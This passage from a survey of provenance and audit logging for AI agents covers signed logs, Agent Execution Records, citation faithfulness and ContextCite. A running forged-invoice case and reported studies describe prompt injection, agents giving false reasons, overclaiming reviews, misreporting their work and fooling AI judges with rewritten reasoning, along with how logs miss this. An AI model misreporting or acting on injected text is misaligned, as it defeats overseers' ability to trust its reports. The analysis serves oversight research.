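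Hu and colleagues argue more broadly for explicit provenance, because an agent may combine add-ons from several suppliers, each of which passed its own safety review, and cause harm that no single review could have caught. Without a record that spans all the add-ons, each party can blame another. Hu and colleagues also want provenance to be available while the agent is running, so that someone can intervene before the harm becomes irreversible. This requires less evidence than an investigation does, because a monitor could hold any payment whose model request contains new bank details without establishing whether those details would have affected the payment.

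### One parent for every event

The caused_by pointer can point to only one event. Foldvik (2026), in *Causal-Temporal Event Graphs*, makes this restriction a formal rule. His graphs are trees in which one event is the root and every other event has exactly one parent, which has an earlier timestamp. They are designed for agents that delegate work to subagents. Each subagent builds its own tree, and the agent that called it attaches the finished tree at the point of delegation. Foldvik proves that the result is always a valid tree, even if some of the agents fail partway.

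He has good reason to allow only one parent, since the rule keeps the main agent from making a claim it cannot support. When a subagent finishes and the main agent takes its next step, something in the subagent's work may have influenced that step, but the main agent has no principled way to say which part unless it inspects that work.

The cost appears when an action has several causes. In the invoice case, the manager's request led the agent to pay, the invoice supplied the amount and the email supplied the account. In the notation of database provenance, this would be a product,

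request · invoice · email,

and a single parent can hold only one of the factors. A chain that runs from the request through the invoice and the email to the payment would include all three as ancestors. But the agent could record the same chain if it had merely read the items in that order.

Foldvik is careful to separate a well-formed graph from a correct one. Take the four events in order: request, invoice, email, payment. The invoice can only have the request as its parent, the email has two possible parents and the payment has three, so there are

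1 · 2 · 3 = 6

well-formed trees. The payment's parent is the request in two of them, the invoice in two and the email in two. The formal rule accepts all six, and the choice among them falls to whoever decides how the agent assigns parents. ActiveGraph can add further links as relations, though behaviours have to supply them. Pollard also gives each step one parent, while Foldvik leaves graphs with several parents for later work.

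Since several trees can fit the same order of events, Foldvik concludes that agents should record causal links as they work, and that investigators should not try to infer them from timing afterwards. This is sound advice for links between a tool call and its result, because the runtime has the information at the time and may lose it later. It helps little with the model's choice of an account number, because the runtime has no link between the email and that choice to record.

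### What signatures and hash chains prove

Several designs protect an agent's log with cryptography. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone later alters an entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The agent's software can also use a secret key to add a digital signature to an entry. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text.

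Syed and Silaghi made 1,470 meaningful changes to Pollard's records, and these checks detected all of them, with no false alarms in 120 control cases. Syed and Silaghi point out that the final hash has to be stored separately from the log, because anyone who can replace both can write a new history that passes every check.

If the invoice agent had signed its payment log, the company could be confident that the entry came from the agent's software and that no employee had edited it afterwards, which would matter if someone suspected a cover-up. The entry would still give the manager's request as the cause and omit the email, because the software can validly sign a false statement.

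Malkapuram, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a signed log and give the approval of an invoice as a sample event. The event contains the agent's identity, the action, the time, a hash of context such as the policy version, and the signature. It has no field for a cause. They write that with such a log, agents cannot "fabricate or modify evidence without detection". This is right about later modification, but an agent can still fabricate evidence by signing an event that is false from the start, and that event will pass the check.

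*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes a more elaborate design that tries to cover the inputs as well. Each step must declare everything it depended on, and a validator compares the declared inputs with stored copies but does not look for undeclared ones. Rhodes and Kang assume that the declaration is complete, and their security proof includes a separate term for the chance that it isn't, which stronger cryptography would not reduce. If the invoice agent's software left the email out of the declaration, the record could still pass validation, and if it included the email, the record would show that the email was available, alongside the policy and everything else.

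### What Article 12 and a draft standard ask for

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records should help people identify risks and monitor the system once it is on the market and in use. The article does not require them to include the cause of each action, whether declared or verified. The obligation is not yet in force. National Law Review reports that an amendment published in July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the new date applies to the chapter containing Article 12. An agent that only pays suppliers would probably fall outside the high-risk categories anyway.

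Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a log format meant to satisfy Article 12. It is an individual's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, with an expiry date of 29 September 2026. Each record's parent is simply the previous record, so the link shows order. The log stores hashes of inputs and outputs and must not contain the raw data. When an agent makes a decision, it must record the decision's type and may add a hash of its reasoning, a confidence score and the policy that governed the decision. The draft does not require anyone to verify that the policy had any effect.

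Sharif's worked example is a payment of £500. The decision record contains "approve", a confidence of 0.97, a count of two alternatives considered and a reference to version 3.2 of the payment policy. The invoice agent could have produced much the same record. An investigator with an exact copy of the mailbox search result could use its hash to confirm that the agent had received the forged email, but nothing in the log would connect the email with the account that the agent paid.

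## Agent Execution Records: checking an agent's report against intercepted tool calls

ActiveGraph's runtime fills in the causal link itself, which makes the link reliable but limits it to the trigger. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, by Oracle engineers Vispute and Kadam, instead describes an Agent Execution Record (AER) in which the model states its reasons at every step. Separate software then checks the agent's account of its tool calls.

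Agent Execution Records calls for agents to state their reasons in fixed fields so that many runs can be compared. A company whose agents handle hundreds of incidents a day may want to know how often an agent changes its plan after the first step, or how often experts disagree with a diagnosis when the agent's confidence is below 0.7. It could extract the answers from transcripts, but agents word their reasons differently in each run.

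### What the agent writes

Vispute and Kadam follow one case throughout. An agent that diagnoses faults receives a ticket about failed connections to a database. The database runs on three linked servers, or nodes, and on each of them a program called a listener accepts incoming connections. The agent first checks that the database's network name works. Its entry for the next step reads roughly as follows:

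| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intent | Check the listener on all nodes to find the failing one |
| Tool call and result | Listener status: nodes 1 and 2 fine, no listener on node 3 |
| Observation | Node 3's listener is down, which explains the failed connections |
| Inference | Immediate cause found but not the root cause, so re-plan and investigate node 3 |

The agent then writes a second version of its plan, with a pointer to this step as the trigger. It eventually concludes that node 3 ran out of memory. Its verdict lists the steps it used as evidence and the explanations it rejected. All of these links are declared causes. The pointer from the new plan to the listener check resembles ActiveGraph's caused_by field, but here the agent supplies it.

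Vispute and Kadam argue that nobody could reliably reconstruct this information later. They imagine two runs in which an agent makes the same listener check. In one, the agent is working through the infrastructure layer by layer. In the other, it has noticed the letters "TNS", which point to the database's network software, in an error message. Both runs leave identical tool calls and saved state, so an investigator cannot recover the reason for the check from them. The model's replies may not help either, since they may contain no stated intent or a rationalization produced afterwards.

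This is a good argument for asking the agent, but it also shows why the answer is hard to check. If the agent in run B wrote down run A's reason, every call would still fit the entry. Recording the reason promptly prevents forgetting and later editing, but the statement can still be false. To test it, an investigator would have to rerun the agent without "TNS" in the error message. The agent in run A should still check the listener at that point, while the agent in run B might try something else first.

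### Are self-reported reasons worth keeping?

Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that the model may give a coherent explanation that does not match how it reached its decision, or fill the fields with plausible but empty phrases. They also note that explanations from different model families vary in style, which a company could mistake for differences in reasoning. A prompt that demands structured reasons may also produce longer explanations without adding insight.

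They give three arguments for keeping the fields anyway:

1. Self-reported reasons are much more useful for analysing behaviour than no structured reasons at all.
2. Medicine and law already rely on self-reported case notes and legal opinions.
3. Researchers can only study how faithful such reasons are once a system collects them.

It is fair to compare AERs with having no structured reasons if the alternative is an ordinary closing message. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final reports with logs of their tool calls in 5,115 sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and on average a report referred to only 9.4% of the session's actions. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the abandoned plan. An AER has an entry for each step and keeps the old plan beside the new one, so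 it should give a reader much more information.

Reasoning that a model writes before it acts can also influence the action. In an experiment from *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), small models had to decide whether to move a file that was locked in one version of a log and unlocked in the other. They never moved the locked file after reasoning about the case themselves. When researchers gave one model, Qwen3-8B, reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs. But the sample AER entries include the tool's output and how long the call took, so the agent must have completed them after acting. The stated intent could be a copy of earlier reasoning or a reconstruction.

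A reader who accepts an agent's stated reasons in place of evidence may be worse off than one who has no stated reasons. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers rewrote only the reasoning of web agents and left their actions and what they had seen unchanged. Models acting as judges then passed many runs that had failed. An investigator can still use a stated reason as a lead to follow up.

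Medical notes are a less reassuring precedent than Vispute and Kadam suggest. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (Berdahl et al., 2019) compared physicians' notes with observations and recordings of 180 patient encounters. The researchers could corroborate 38.5% of the symptom groups recorded as asked about and 53.2% of the body systems recorded as examined. Notes also leave things out. In one comparison included in the systematic review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* (2009), records captured only 31% of the occasions when doctors advised patients about smoking.

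Hospitals still need notes to hand patients from one doctor to another, and agents' records could be useful in the same way despite many errors. But these studies compared notes with what doctors said and did, and did not test whether a doctor's stated reason for a treatment was what led to the choice. An AER adds that kind of stated reason. The legal comparison is weak because an appeal court asks whether a judge's stated reasons support the ruling, which they can do even if something else led the judge to it, while someone investigating an agent needs to know what produced the action.

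To study faithfulness, Vispute and Kadam propose comparing the agent's confidence with experts' verdicts. This would show whether the agent is more confident when its diagnosis is more likely to be right, but an agent could do well on that test and still misreport its reasons. They also propose testing whether agents that say they will check the network name actually do so. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) suggests that most would pass. The agents in that study almost always carried out the decision they stated, and the larger gaps that appeared at first came from software that misread their text. However, carrying out a stated decision does not show that the reason the agent gave for it was the real one.

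The AER design includes a feature, "mock replay", that could support a better test. It reruns an old investigation with its recorded tool results. Vispute and Kadam intend it for comparing a new model or prompt with the old one. An investigator could instead begin to test a declared cause by keeping the model and prompt fixed and changing one recorded result, such as the error message containing "TNS".

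### Comparing the report with an outside log

Vispute and Kadam check the agent's account of its actions against logs from outside programs that monitor its tools, commands and files. The agent cannot alter these logs. After each session, a script compares them with the agent's report. A call counts as hidden if it appears only in the logs and as fabricated if it appears only in the report. If a call appears in both, the script compares the tool's name and the inputs.

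In one error of the kind this check catches, an agent reported searching the Montreal region when its call had gone to Ashburn, Virginia. An engineer who read only the report could wrongly conclude that the agent had searched Montreal. Comparing the report with the intercepted call exposes the error without requiring anyone to know what the model was thinking.

The script also produces a fidelity score between 0 and 1. Vispute and Kadam list its parts as coverage of tool requests, coverage of commands, tool match rate, fabrication rate and hidden call rate. They do not give formulas for them or explain how to combine them.

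Suppose an agent reports nine calls and the outside log contains ten, all of them tool requests. The script can pair eight. All eight pairs name the same tool, but in one the report gives Montreal and the log gives Ashburn. With the most natural denominators, the results are:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 8 paired calls / 10 logged calls | 0.80 |
| Hidden call rate | 2 unreported calls / 10 logged calls | 0.20 |
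| Fabrication rate | 1 unlogged call / 9 reported calls | 0.11 |
| Tool match rate | 8 matching names / 8 pairs | 1.00 |
| Input match rate | 7 matching inputs / 8 pairs | 0.88 |

The script compares inputs, but the five parts that Vispute and Kadam list don't include an input match rate. If the Montreal error were the only one in the run, all five parts would be perfect. The rates also give every call equal weight, so two hidden directory listings would lower coverage as much as two hidden deletions. An investigator should read the list of mismatches and not rely on the score.

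Using a script for the comparison is sensible. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model judge whether logs supported agents' claims. In a sample of 99 claims, the model marked 67% as supported, while a person who read the same logs marked 36%. The researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

Software between the model and the tool can alter a call, so a mismatch between the agent's report and the outside log does not always mean that the agent misreported its request. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examines 47,828 shell calls from real use. The command tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, changed 12.0% of the calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text. An accurate report of the request can look false if the log records the command that ran. If the log instead records the request before the change, it can match the report even though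 the command never ran in that form.

Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, keep what an agent reports separate from what their monitor records on the machine. Their system can link a command to a running process only if exactly one observed process fits. Even then the link may be wrong, because the monitor may have missed the true process and left an unrelated one as the only candidate. In three test workloads, the portable version of the monitor also increased median running time by 62% to 409%.

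### A perfect score with a false reason

Suppose the invoice agent keeps an AER. It fetches the invoice, searches the mailbox and sends the payment, and it reports all three calls with their exact inputs, including the new account number. The report gets the best possible score on every measure, because coverage and both match rates are 3/3 = 1, and the fabrication and hidden call rates are 0/3 = 0.

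As in the earlier variant of the case, the forged email also said that the usual phone call to the supplier could wait, and the agent skipped the call. In the intent field, the agent wrote that it did so because the manager wanted the payment made today. Suppose that in repeated runs, the agent arranges the call whenever the email omits the sentence about the call, even though the manager's request stays the same. The stated reason is then false, but the outside log cannot show this, because a call that the agent never made leaves nothing to intercept.

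The database example contains a simpler error that the script would also miss. In the first step, the agent looks up the database's network name and gets three addresses. It records that all three are "responding", and later rules out a network failure on the grounds that all nodes were reachable. But looking up a name does not contact the machines at those addresses. The tool, input and output would all match the outside log, even though the lookup did not show that the machines were responding. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that their check does not solve the problem of whether stated reasoning is faithful.

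Checking calls is still worthwhile. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents running on twelve models to review sets of files, then used the transcripts to see which files the agents had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, there was at least one file from which the agent saw no distinctive line. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed a full review or did not disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file.

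Checking a report against intercepted tool calls would miss many other errors. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 reports. They also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them. Only 3.8% misreported which actions the agent had taken, while 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The push and the health check had both happened, but the healthy result was for the previous version.

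Another 7.4% of the claims presented an unproven cause as established. One, for example, blamed a particular audio component for a program's silence when the tests had not isolated it. These claims explain software faults, but Yang and colleagues have no category for false accounts of an agent's own reasons, which users would rarely be able to challenge.

Vispute and Kadam have tried AERs in a preliminary deployment but report no fidelity scores from it. They estimate storage needs from a stylized ten-step investigation and describe the other evaluations as future work. In one of these, experts would rate the stated intent in 50 steps. An expert can judge whether an intent makes sense, but both reasons for checking the listener in the outage example make sense, so that judgment would not distinguish between them.

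### PROV-AGENT: recording from inside the program

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C's PROV format with terms for AI agents, tool runs, prompts and model responses. A programmer marks each tool function that the system should record, and a wrapper around the model saves every prompt and response. The model therefore does not write the record. However, the system records only what the programmer has connected to it, and Wong and Chen warn that this kind of instrumentation can miss a process that a tool starts internally.

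The test workflow imitates metal 3D printing. After each layer, a language model chooses among control options for the next one, using scores from a physics simulation and its own earlier decisions. Souza and colleagues want users to be able to ask which input data led to a decision. The query follows the "used" links and returns the scores, the simulation results and the previous decision. These results show what information was available at that step, but not what influenced the model's choice.

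Another query, meant to find the reasoning behind the decision on layer 2, retrieves the model's response. Any explanation in that response is a declared cause. The record shows which model wrote it and which prompt it was answering, but not whether the explanation is true. The published evaluation consists of example queries and does not measure how complete or accurate the links are. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development.

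### K-Dense: separating the log from the notebook

*K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant that keeps two records. The agent writes a notebook of hypotheses, methods, observations and decisions. The application around it writes a provenance log, which the agent has no tool to add to. Each log entry records a tool call, its inputs and the files it read or wrote, with a hash of each file's contents.

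The application also labels each link between a step and a file by the evidence for it. If a tool names the file it opens, the link is "observed". If the agent runs a script, the application compares the working folder before and after, and labels the link "inferred" when another step could have made the same change. A link that only the model asserted is "declared", and the application never upgrades that label. Investigators can therefore see which links rest only on the model's claim. The merged PROV exports described earlier would lose this distinction.

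The application also uses the hashes to detect outdated citations in the notebook. Suppose the agent writes that a figure supports a hypothesis, then fixes a bug and produces the figure again. The application marks the citation as stale, so the reader knows it refers to an earlier version. The application does not assess whether either version led the agent to its conclusion.

Brueckner and colleagues contrast their approach with PROV-AGENT, which places its instrumentation inside the agent's program. The approaches do differ, but the difference is easy to overstate because ordinary software writes the record in both systems. K-Dense records every tool call without requiring each one to be marked separately, and it can detect files that a script changed. But the same application runs the agent and keeps the log, so the log is not fully independent. The agent's commands also run with the researcher's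 permissions, whereas Vispute and Kadam store their outside logs where the agent cannot change them.

The log still omits software library versions, random seeds and any work sent to remote machines. It can also miss a file change if a command finishes before the application completes its first scan of the folder.

Of these systems, K-Dense has had the largest evaluation, but it did not test the provenance log. Brueckner and colleagues gave K-Dense and two commercial platforms twenty research tasks and scored the files each delivered. K-Dense averaged 64.5% of the available points for whether others could regenerate, trace and audit the work, compared with 38.3% and 26.0% for the other two. The credit for recording the software environment was based on files the agent had written itself. Brueckner and colleagues work for the company that makes K-Dense, and they ran the evaluation themselves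 with a single AI judge, which could identify the platform from the files.

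## Citations: when the source a model names is not the source it used

Most people encounter declared causes as citations. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a research assistant searches for documents and adds some of them to the model's context. The model then writes an answer, with a number after each sentence that points to a document. The model writes the number as part of its answer, so the number does not prove that the sentence came from that document, though a reader may assume it does. It is the same kind of evidence as the cause the invoice agent entered in the payment log.

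### Correct citations and faithful citations

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. Suppose a model is given a document that names Berlin as the capital of Germany. Asked for the capital, it answers "Berlin" and cites the document. The citation is correct, but faithful only if the document helped produce the answer. The model may instead have learned the answer in training and then attached a document that agreed, which the paper calls post-rationalization. The output would be the same either way, so nobody can tell which happened by reading it.

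A correct citation is often enough for someone who only wants to check a fact, although a model that searches for sources agreeing with its answer may skip one that disagrees. An investigator needs to know whether the citation is faithful, meaning that the model actually used the source, and whether anything influenced the agent without supporting what it did. Wang and colleagues give the example of a false item in an agent's memory, which can cause an action without justifying it, as the forged email did.

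The word "faithful" has no settled meaning in this field. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) calls a citation faithful if its source supports the claim, but Wallat and colleagues would call that citation correct. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) looks for the agent responsible for a citation mistake in a research system. It checks whether each agent's text follows from its inputs and whether the agent passed on the citation markers, but not whether a source changed the answer. *ProvenAI* (2026) separately scores the answer, the citations and the effect of removing each document.

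### Planting words in other documents

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. They gave it real search questions with five Wikipedia passages each. They then copied a short phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", into a passage the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked again. The model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage was random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. They ran no comparison without the planted phrase, so some of these citations might have appeared anyway.

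Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added that comparison, using the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and four planted words. When they planted the words in a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited, the citation moved there in 14.0% of cases on the same kind of search questions. The figures were 9.1% and 14.8% on two other sets of Wikipedia questions, and 2.9% on web texts. The comparison made the most difference for passages that the answer already cited elsewhere. By a loose count, the model cited all of these without planting and 79% to 90% of them after it, so the high rate was not an effect of planting.

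In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article was still in its context.

They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web texts. However, the agents worked from fixed passages and could not search for themselves.

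These experiments show that a few matching words can move a citation without changing the answer, but they don't show where the answer came from. The first citation in the Joker case may well have been faithful. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more charitable reading, since their prompt told the model to answer from the passages and the planted words really were in the cartoon summary.

### Changing the fact in every document

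In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) test whether a model's answer came from the passages it was given. They pick a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages, replace it with a false one throughout the passages, including the titles, and ask again. If the model reports the false number, it took the number from the passages. If it repeats the original, they conclude that it used its memory from training. In one case the edited passages gave 1866, but the model still wrote that the Seljuk Empire began in 1037 and cited two of those passages.

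The share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 13.3% for the largest tested (14 billion parameters), and was 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. In the four largest models, between 89% and 100% of the answers from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for answers from the passages. Investigators therefore can't reliably identify answers from memory by looking for missing citations.

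The rate depends on how far the false year is from the true one. For the 14-billion-parameter model, it was 8.5% when the false year was off by two to five years and 17.6% when it was off by more than a century. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, and a model that does so may still have relied on the passage when the date was right. Abbas and colleagues accept that they partly measure resistance to contrary evidence, so the figures for small changes are more informative.

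Their first version left the titles unedited. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might then have 2029 in its text, and a model that copied 2016 from the title would seem to be answering from memory. Correcting this cut the rate for the 7-billion-parameter model from 18.7% to 8.2%. An investigator who overlooks one copy of a fact can also mistake copying for memory.

Abbas and colleagues also tried software that checks whether a passage supports a claim, and it separated the two kinds of answer no better than chance. This failure is unavoidable in ordinary use, because a post-rationalized citation can point to a document that supports the claim. In the experiment, though, the edited passages contradicted the answers from memory, so the software should have flagged those answers as unsupported.

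### How ContextCite scores sources

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, ignore the model's citations and measure which parts of the context made its answer likely. The method has five steps:

1. Split the context into n sources, usually sentences.
2. Delete a random subset, giving each source an even chance of deletion.
3. Compute the probability p that the model would write its original answer from what remains.
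4. Repeat with other random subsets, for example 32 times in all.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the result from the sources present.

The linear model has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ,

where vᵢ is 1 if source i was present and 0 if not. The left side is the log-odds of the answer, which can take any value, whereas p must stay between 0 and 1. Each weight wᵢ is the score of a source. The fitting method, LASSO, penalizes large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences.

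Suppose an assistant answers that Alder Print's invoice is due on 30 June and cites the supplier's contract. Its context holds the invoice, which gives the due date, the contract, which sets payment terms of 30 days, and the company's payment policy. Five runs might give these invented figures:

| Invoice | Contract | Policy | p | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Present | 0.95 | 2.94 |
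| Deleted | Present | Present | 0.12 | −1.99 |
| Present | Deleted | Present | 0.88 | 1.99 |
| Deleted | Deleted | Present | 0.05 | −2.94 |
| Present | Present | Deleted | 0.95 | 2.94 |

Deleting the invoice lowers the log-odds by 4.93, whether or not the contract is there. Deleting the contract lowers them by 0.95, and deleting the policy changes nothing. These differences are the weights before LASSO shrinks them slightly, with b = −2.94. The answer cites the contract but depended mostly on the invoice. If only the contract were present, which nobody has tested, the log-odds should be −2.94 + 0.95 = −1.99, which gives p = 0.12.

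### Accuracy and cost

Researchers test such scores by using them to predict the effects of new random deletions, then comparing the predicted order with the actual one. A result of 1 means the two orders match, and 0 means they are unrelated. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) report results of 0.77 to 0.97 for ContextCite across three models and three datasets, higher than those of three other methods.

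Another test is to remove the top-scoring sources and see how much less likely the answer becomes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite with 32 deletions matched or beat the alternatives they tried, including removing each source in turn. Later results are mixed. Trinh and colleagues found that on Qwen3-8B, removing the top source chosen by another method, AttriBoT, lowered the answer's log-probability 1.6 to 2 times as much as removing ContextCite's choice. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ContextCite's choice usually had the larger effect.

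ContextCite can also expose a source that the model had no reason to cite. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in documents, and in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B the hidden text got the highest score. In two smaller sets of attacks on another model, it scored highest in 85% and 90% of cases. In one of the failures, the instruction changed only a detail of the answer. A new account number in an otherwise normal payment is a similar change, so an investigator should score the number by itself, which ContextCite allows.

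With 32 deletions, the analysis takes about 32 times as much computation as the original answer. The runs can happen in parallel and be reused for every statement in the answer. Removing each sentence in turn would take about 166 runs for an average article in one of the datasets. Analysing agents takes more computation because their contexts are long and they produce many outputs. *Tokengeist* (2026) applies ContextCite to agent conversations, using 64 passes over the conversation for each analysis. At that rate, analysing one statement from each of the 103 model calls in ActiveGraph's demonstration would take 6,592 passes.

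Newer methods try to reduce the computation required. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes a scoring model that works across many answers without being refitted for each one. It uses attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that control how much it draws on each earlier piece of text. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that, under a stability condition, estimating the effect of removing each part of the context separately to a given accuracy need not take more model calls as the context gets longer. They tried their algorithm, which needs access to the model's internals, on a model with one billion parameters.

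ContextCite needs the probability a model assigns to a given text, and Abbas and colleagues note that closed frontier models do not expose this. With those models, an investigator has to remove documents and compare the answers.

### Repeated facts, joint sources and prior knowledge

A linear model assumes that each source adds the same amount whatever else is present. Suppose the context includes a reminder email that repeats the invoice's due date, so either document is enough and the answer is overdetermined. Or suppose the invoice gives only its date of issue, 31 May, so the model needs the contract's 30-day term as well. Let p be 0.95 when the model has enough information and 0.05 when it doesn't. An ordinary linear fit to all four combinations of the two documents then gives:

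| | Either document is enough | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of each document | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| Fall in log-odds without one | 0 | 5.89 |
| Fall in log-odds without both | 5.89 | 5.89 |

The scores are identical in two opposite situations. An investigator can distinguish them by removing the high-scoring documents one at a time and then together. In tests by Trinh and colleagues, ContextCite did worst on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. That fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

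*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that about a fifth of the questions in a sample from one benchmark of long documents relied on a fact that also appeared outside the place marked as its source. The researchers tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, on questions with such copies. The models kept 76% to 94% of their correct answers when only the marked place was masked, and 20% to 53% when every known copy was masked. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the share fell from 94% to 53%. When the researchers ran ContextCite on one of the other models, the marked passage got about a third of the score it would have had as the only source.

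Removing a passage from a model's context can also seem harmless because the model already learned its content in training. Trinh and colleagues trained models further on certain documents, then supplied passages from those documents as context. Scores for these passages fell under ContextCite and two other methods. The researchers consider this a fault because the passages still helped to answer the question. For an investigator, the lower scores are right, since the answer depended less on the passages. But an investigator cannot tell from a low score alone why it is low. When the researchers used the scores to separate passages the model had trained on from new ones, even the best method was right only 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

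*SelfCite* (2025) has the same ambiguity because it trains models to cite with a reward based on the effects of removing sources. Citing a sentence that supports the answer may earn little reward if the model could already state the fact without it.

An investigator can ask the question again without any documents, but this shows only what the model could have remembered. Abbas and colleagues found 220 answers for which Qwen2.5-7B could produce the year unaided, but in 191 of them it still followed the false year in the passages.

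Earlier sentences in an answer can also hide a source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." If someone deletes the document with the birth year and scores only the second sentence, that sentence remains likely because the first is still in the answer. *Tokengeist* traces each statement back through the earlier text that led to it, which improved ContextCite's results for every model tested.

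### When a cited document had no effect

If an investigator removes the cited document and the answer stays the same, the document was unnecessary, given everything else the model had. It may still support the claim, and the model may still have used it. Yuan and colleagues discuss a system that withholds an answer if masking the cited passage doesn't change the answer. They estimate that for facts with copies, this rule would have rejected 86% of one model's correct answers.

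Further tests can narrow down the explanation:

| Test | Result | What the investigator may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove every known copy of the fact | The answer changes | The answer depended on the fact, but any copy could have supplied it |
| Remove every known copy of the fact | The answer stays | The model could answer from memory, or from a copy the investigator missed |
| Put the same plausible false value in every copy | The model reports the false value | The model took the value from the documents in this run |
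| Put the same plausible false value in every copy | The model keeps the original value | It used memory or a missed copy, or it rejected the false value |

None of these tests can identify which of two identical copies the model used. An investigator could put a different false value in each copy and see which value the model reports, but the model would then have to choose between conflicting documents, which it did not have to do in the original run.

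In the invoice case, the model could hardly have learned the forger's new account number in training, so memory is not a plausible explanation. If the agent still pays that account after the investigator removes the email, it probably found another copy of the number, for example in the supplier database.

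## Experiments in which models leave out what decided their answer

A citation is a simple declared cause because it points to a document that someone can remove. But most of an agent's explanations are ordinary prose about why it did something. Psychologists worked out decades ago how to test such explanations when people give them.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, varied one feature of a situation, measured its effect on what people did, and asked them why they had done it. In one study, 52 passersby judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

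In another study, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. Cues like this raised the share of students who gave the expected word, here "Tide", from 10% to 20%. When explaining their answers, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box. Some of them may have been right, since about half of the students who gave the expected word would have given it without the cue, but the experiment can't show which ones.

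People also credited causes that had no effect. In an older experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, people had to get hold of two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at the same time. The experimenter casually set one swinging, and most people soon thought of making a pendulum. Some had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which did not help anyone solve the problem. Everyone who had seen the twirling said it had helped and denied that the swinging cord had.

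Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain themselves by judging which causes are plausible, not by recalling what happened in their minds. Such explanations will be accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. A payment policy is a very plausible cause of a payment, so an explanation of this kind would include the policy whether or not it affected the payment.

The finding has limits, since Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes described by nine attributes, then asked how much each attribute had counted. The answers correlated strongly with the weights that best fitted the choices, at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies, and at 0.57 in a third about films. People also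 described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen every choice. A philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that the stocking study tested knowledge of what caused a decision process, not knowledge of the process itself. This may answer the study's challenge to introspection, but the study still matters to investigators because they are looking for the cause.

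### The hint test

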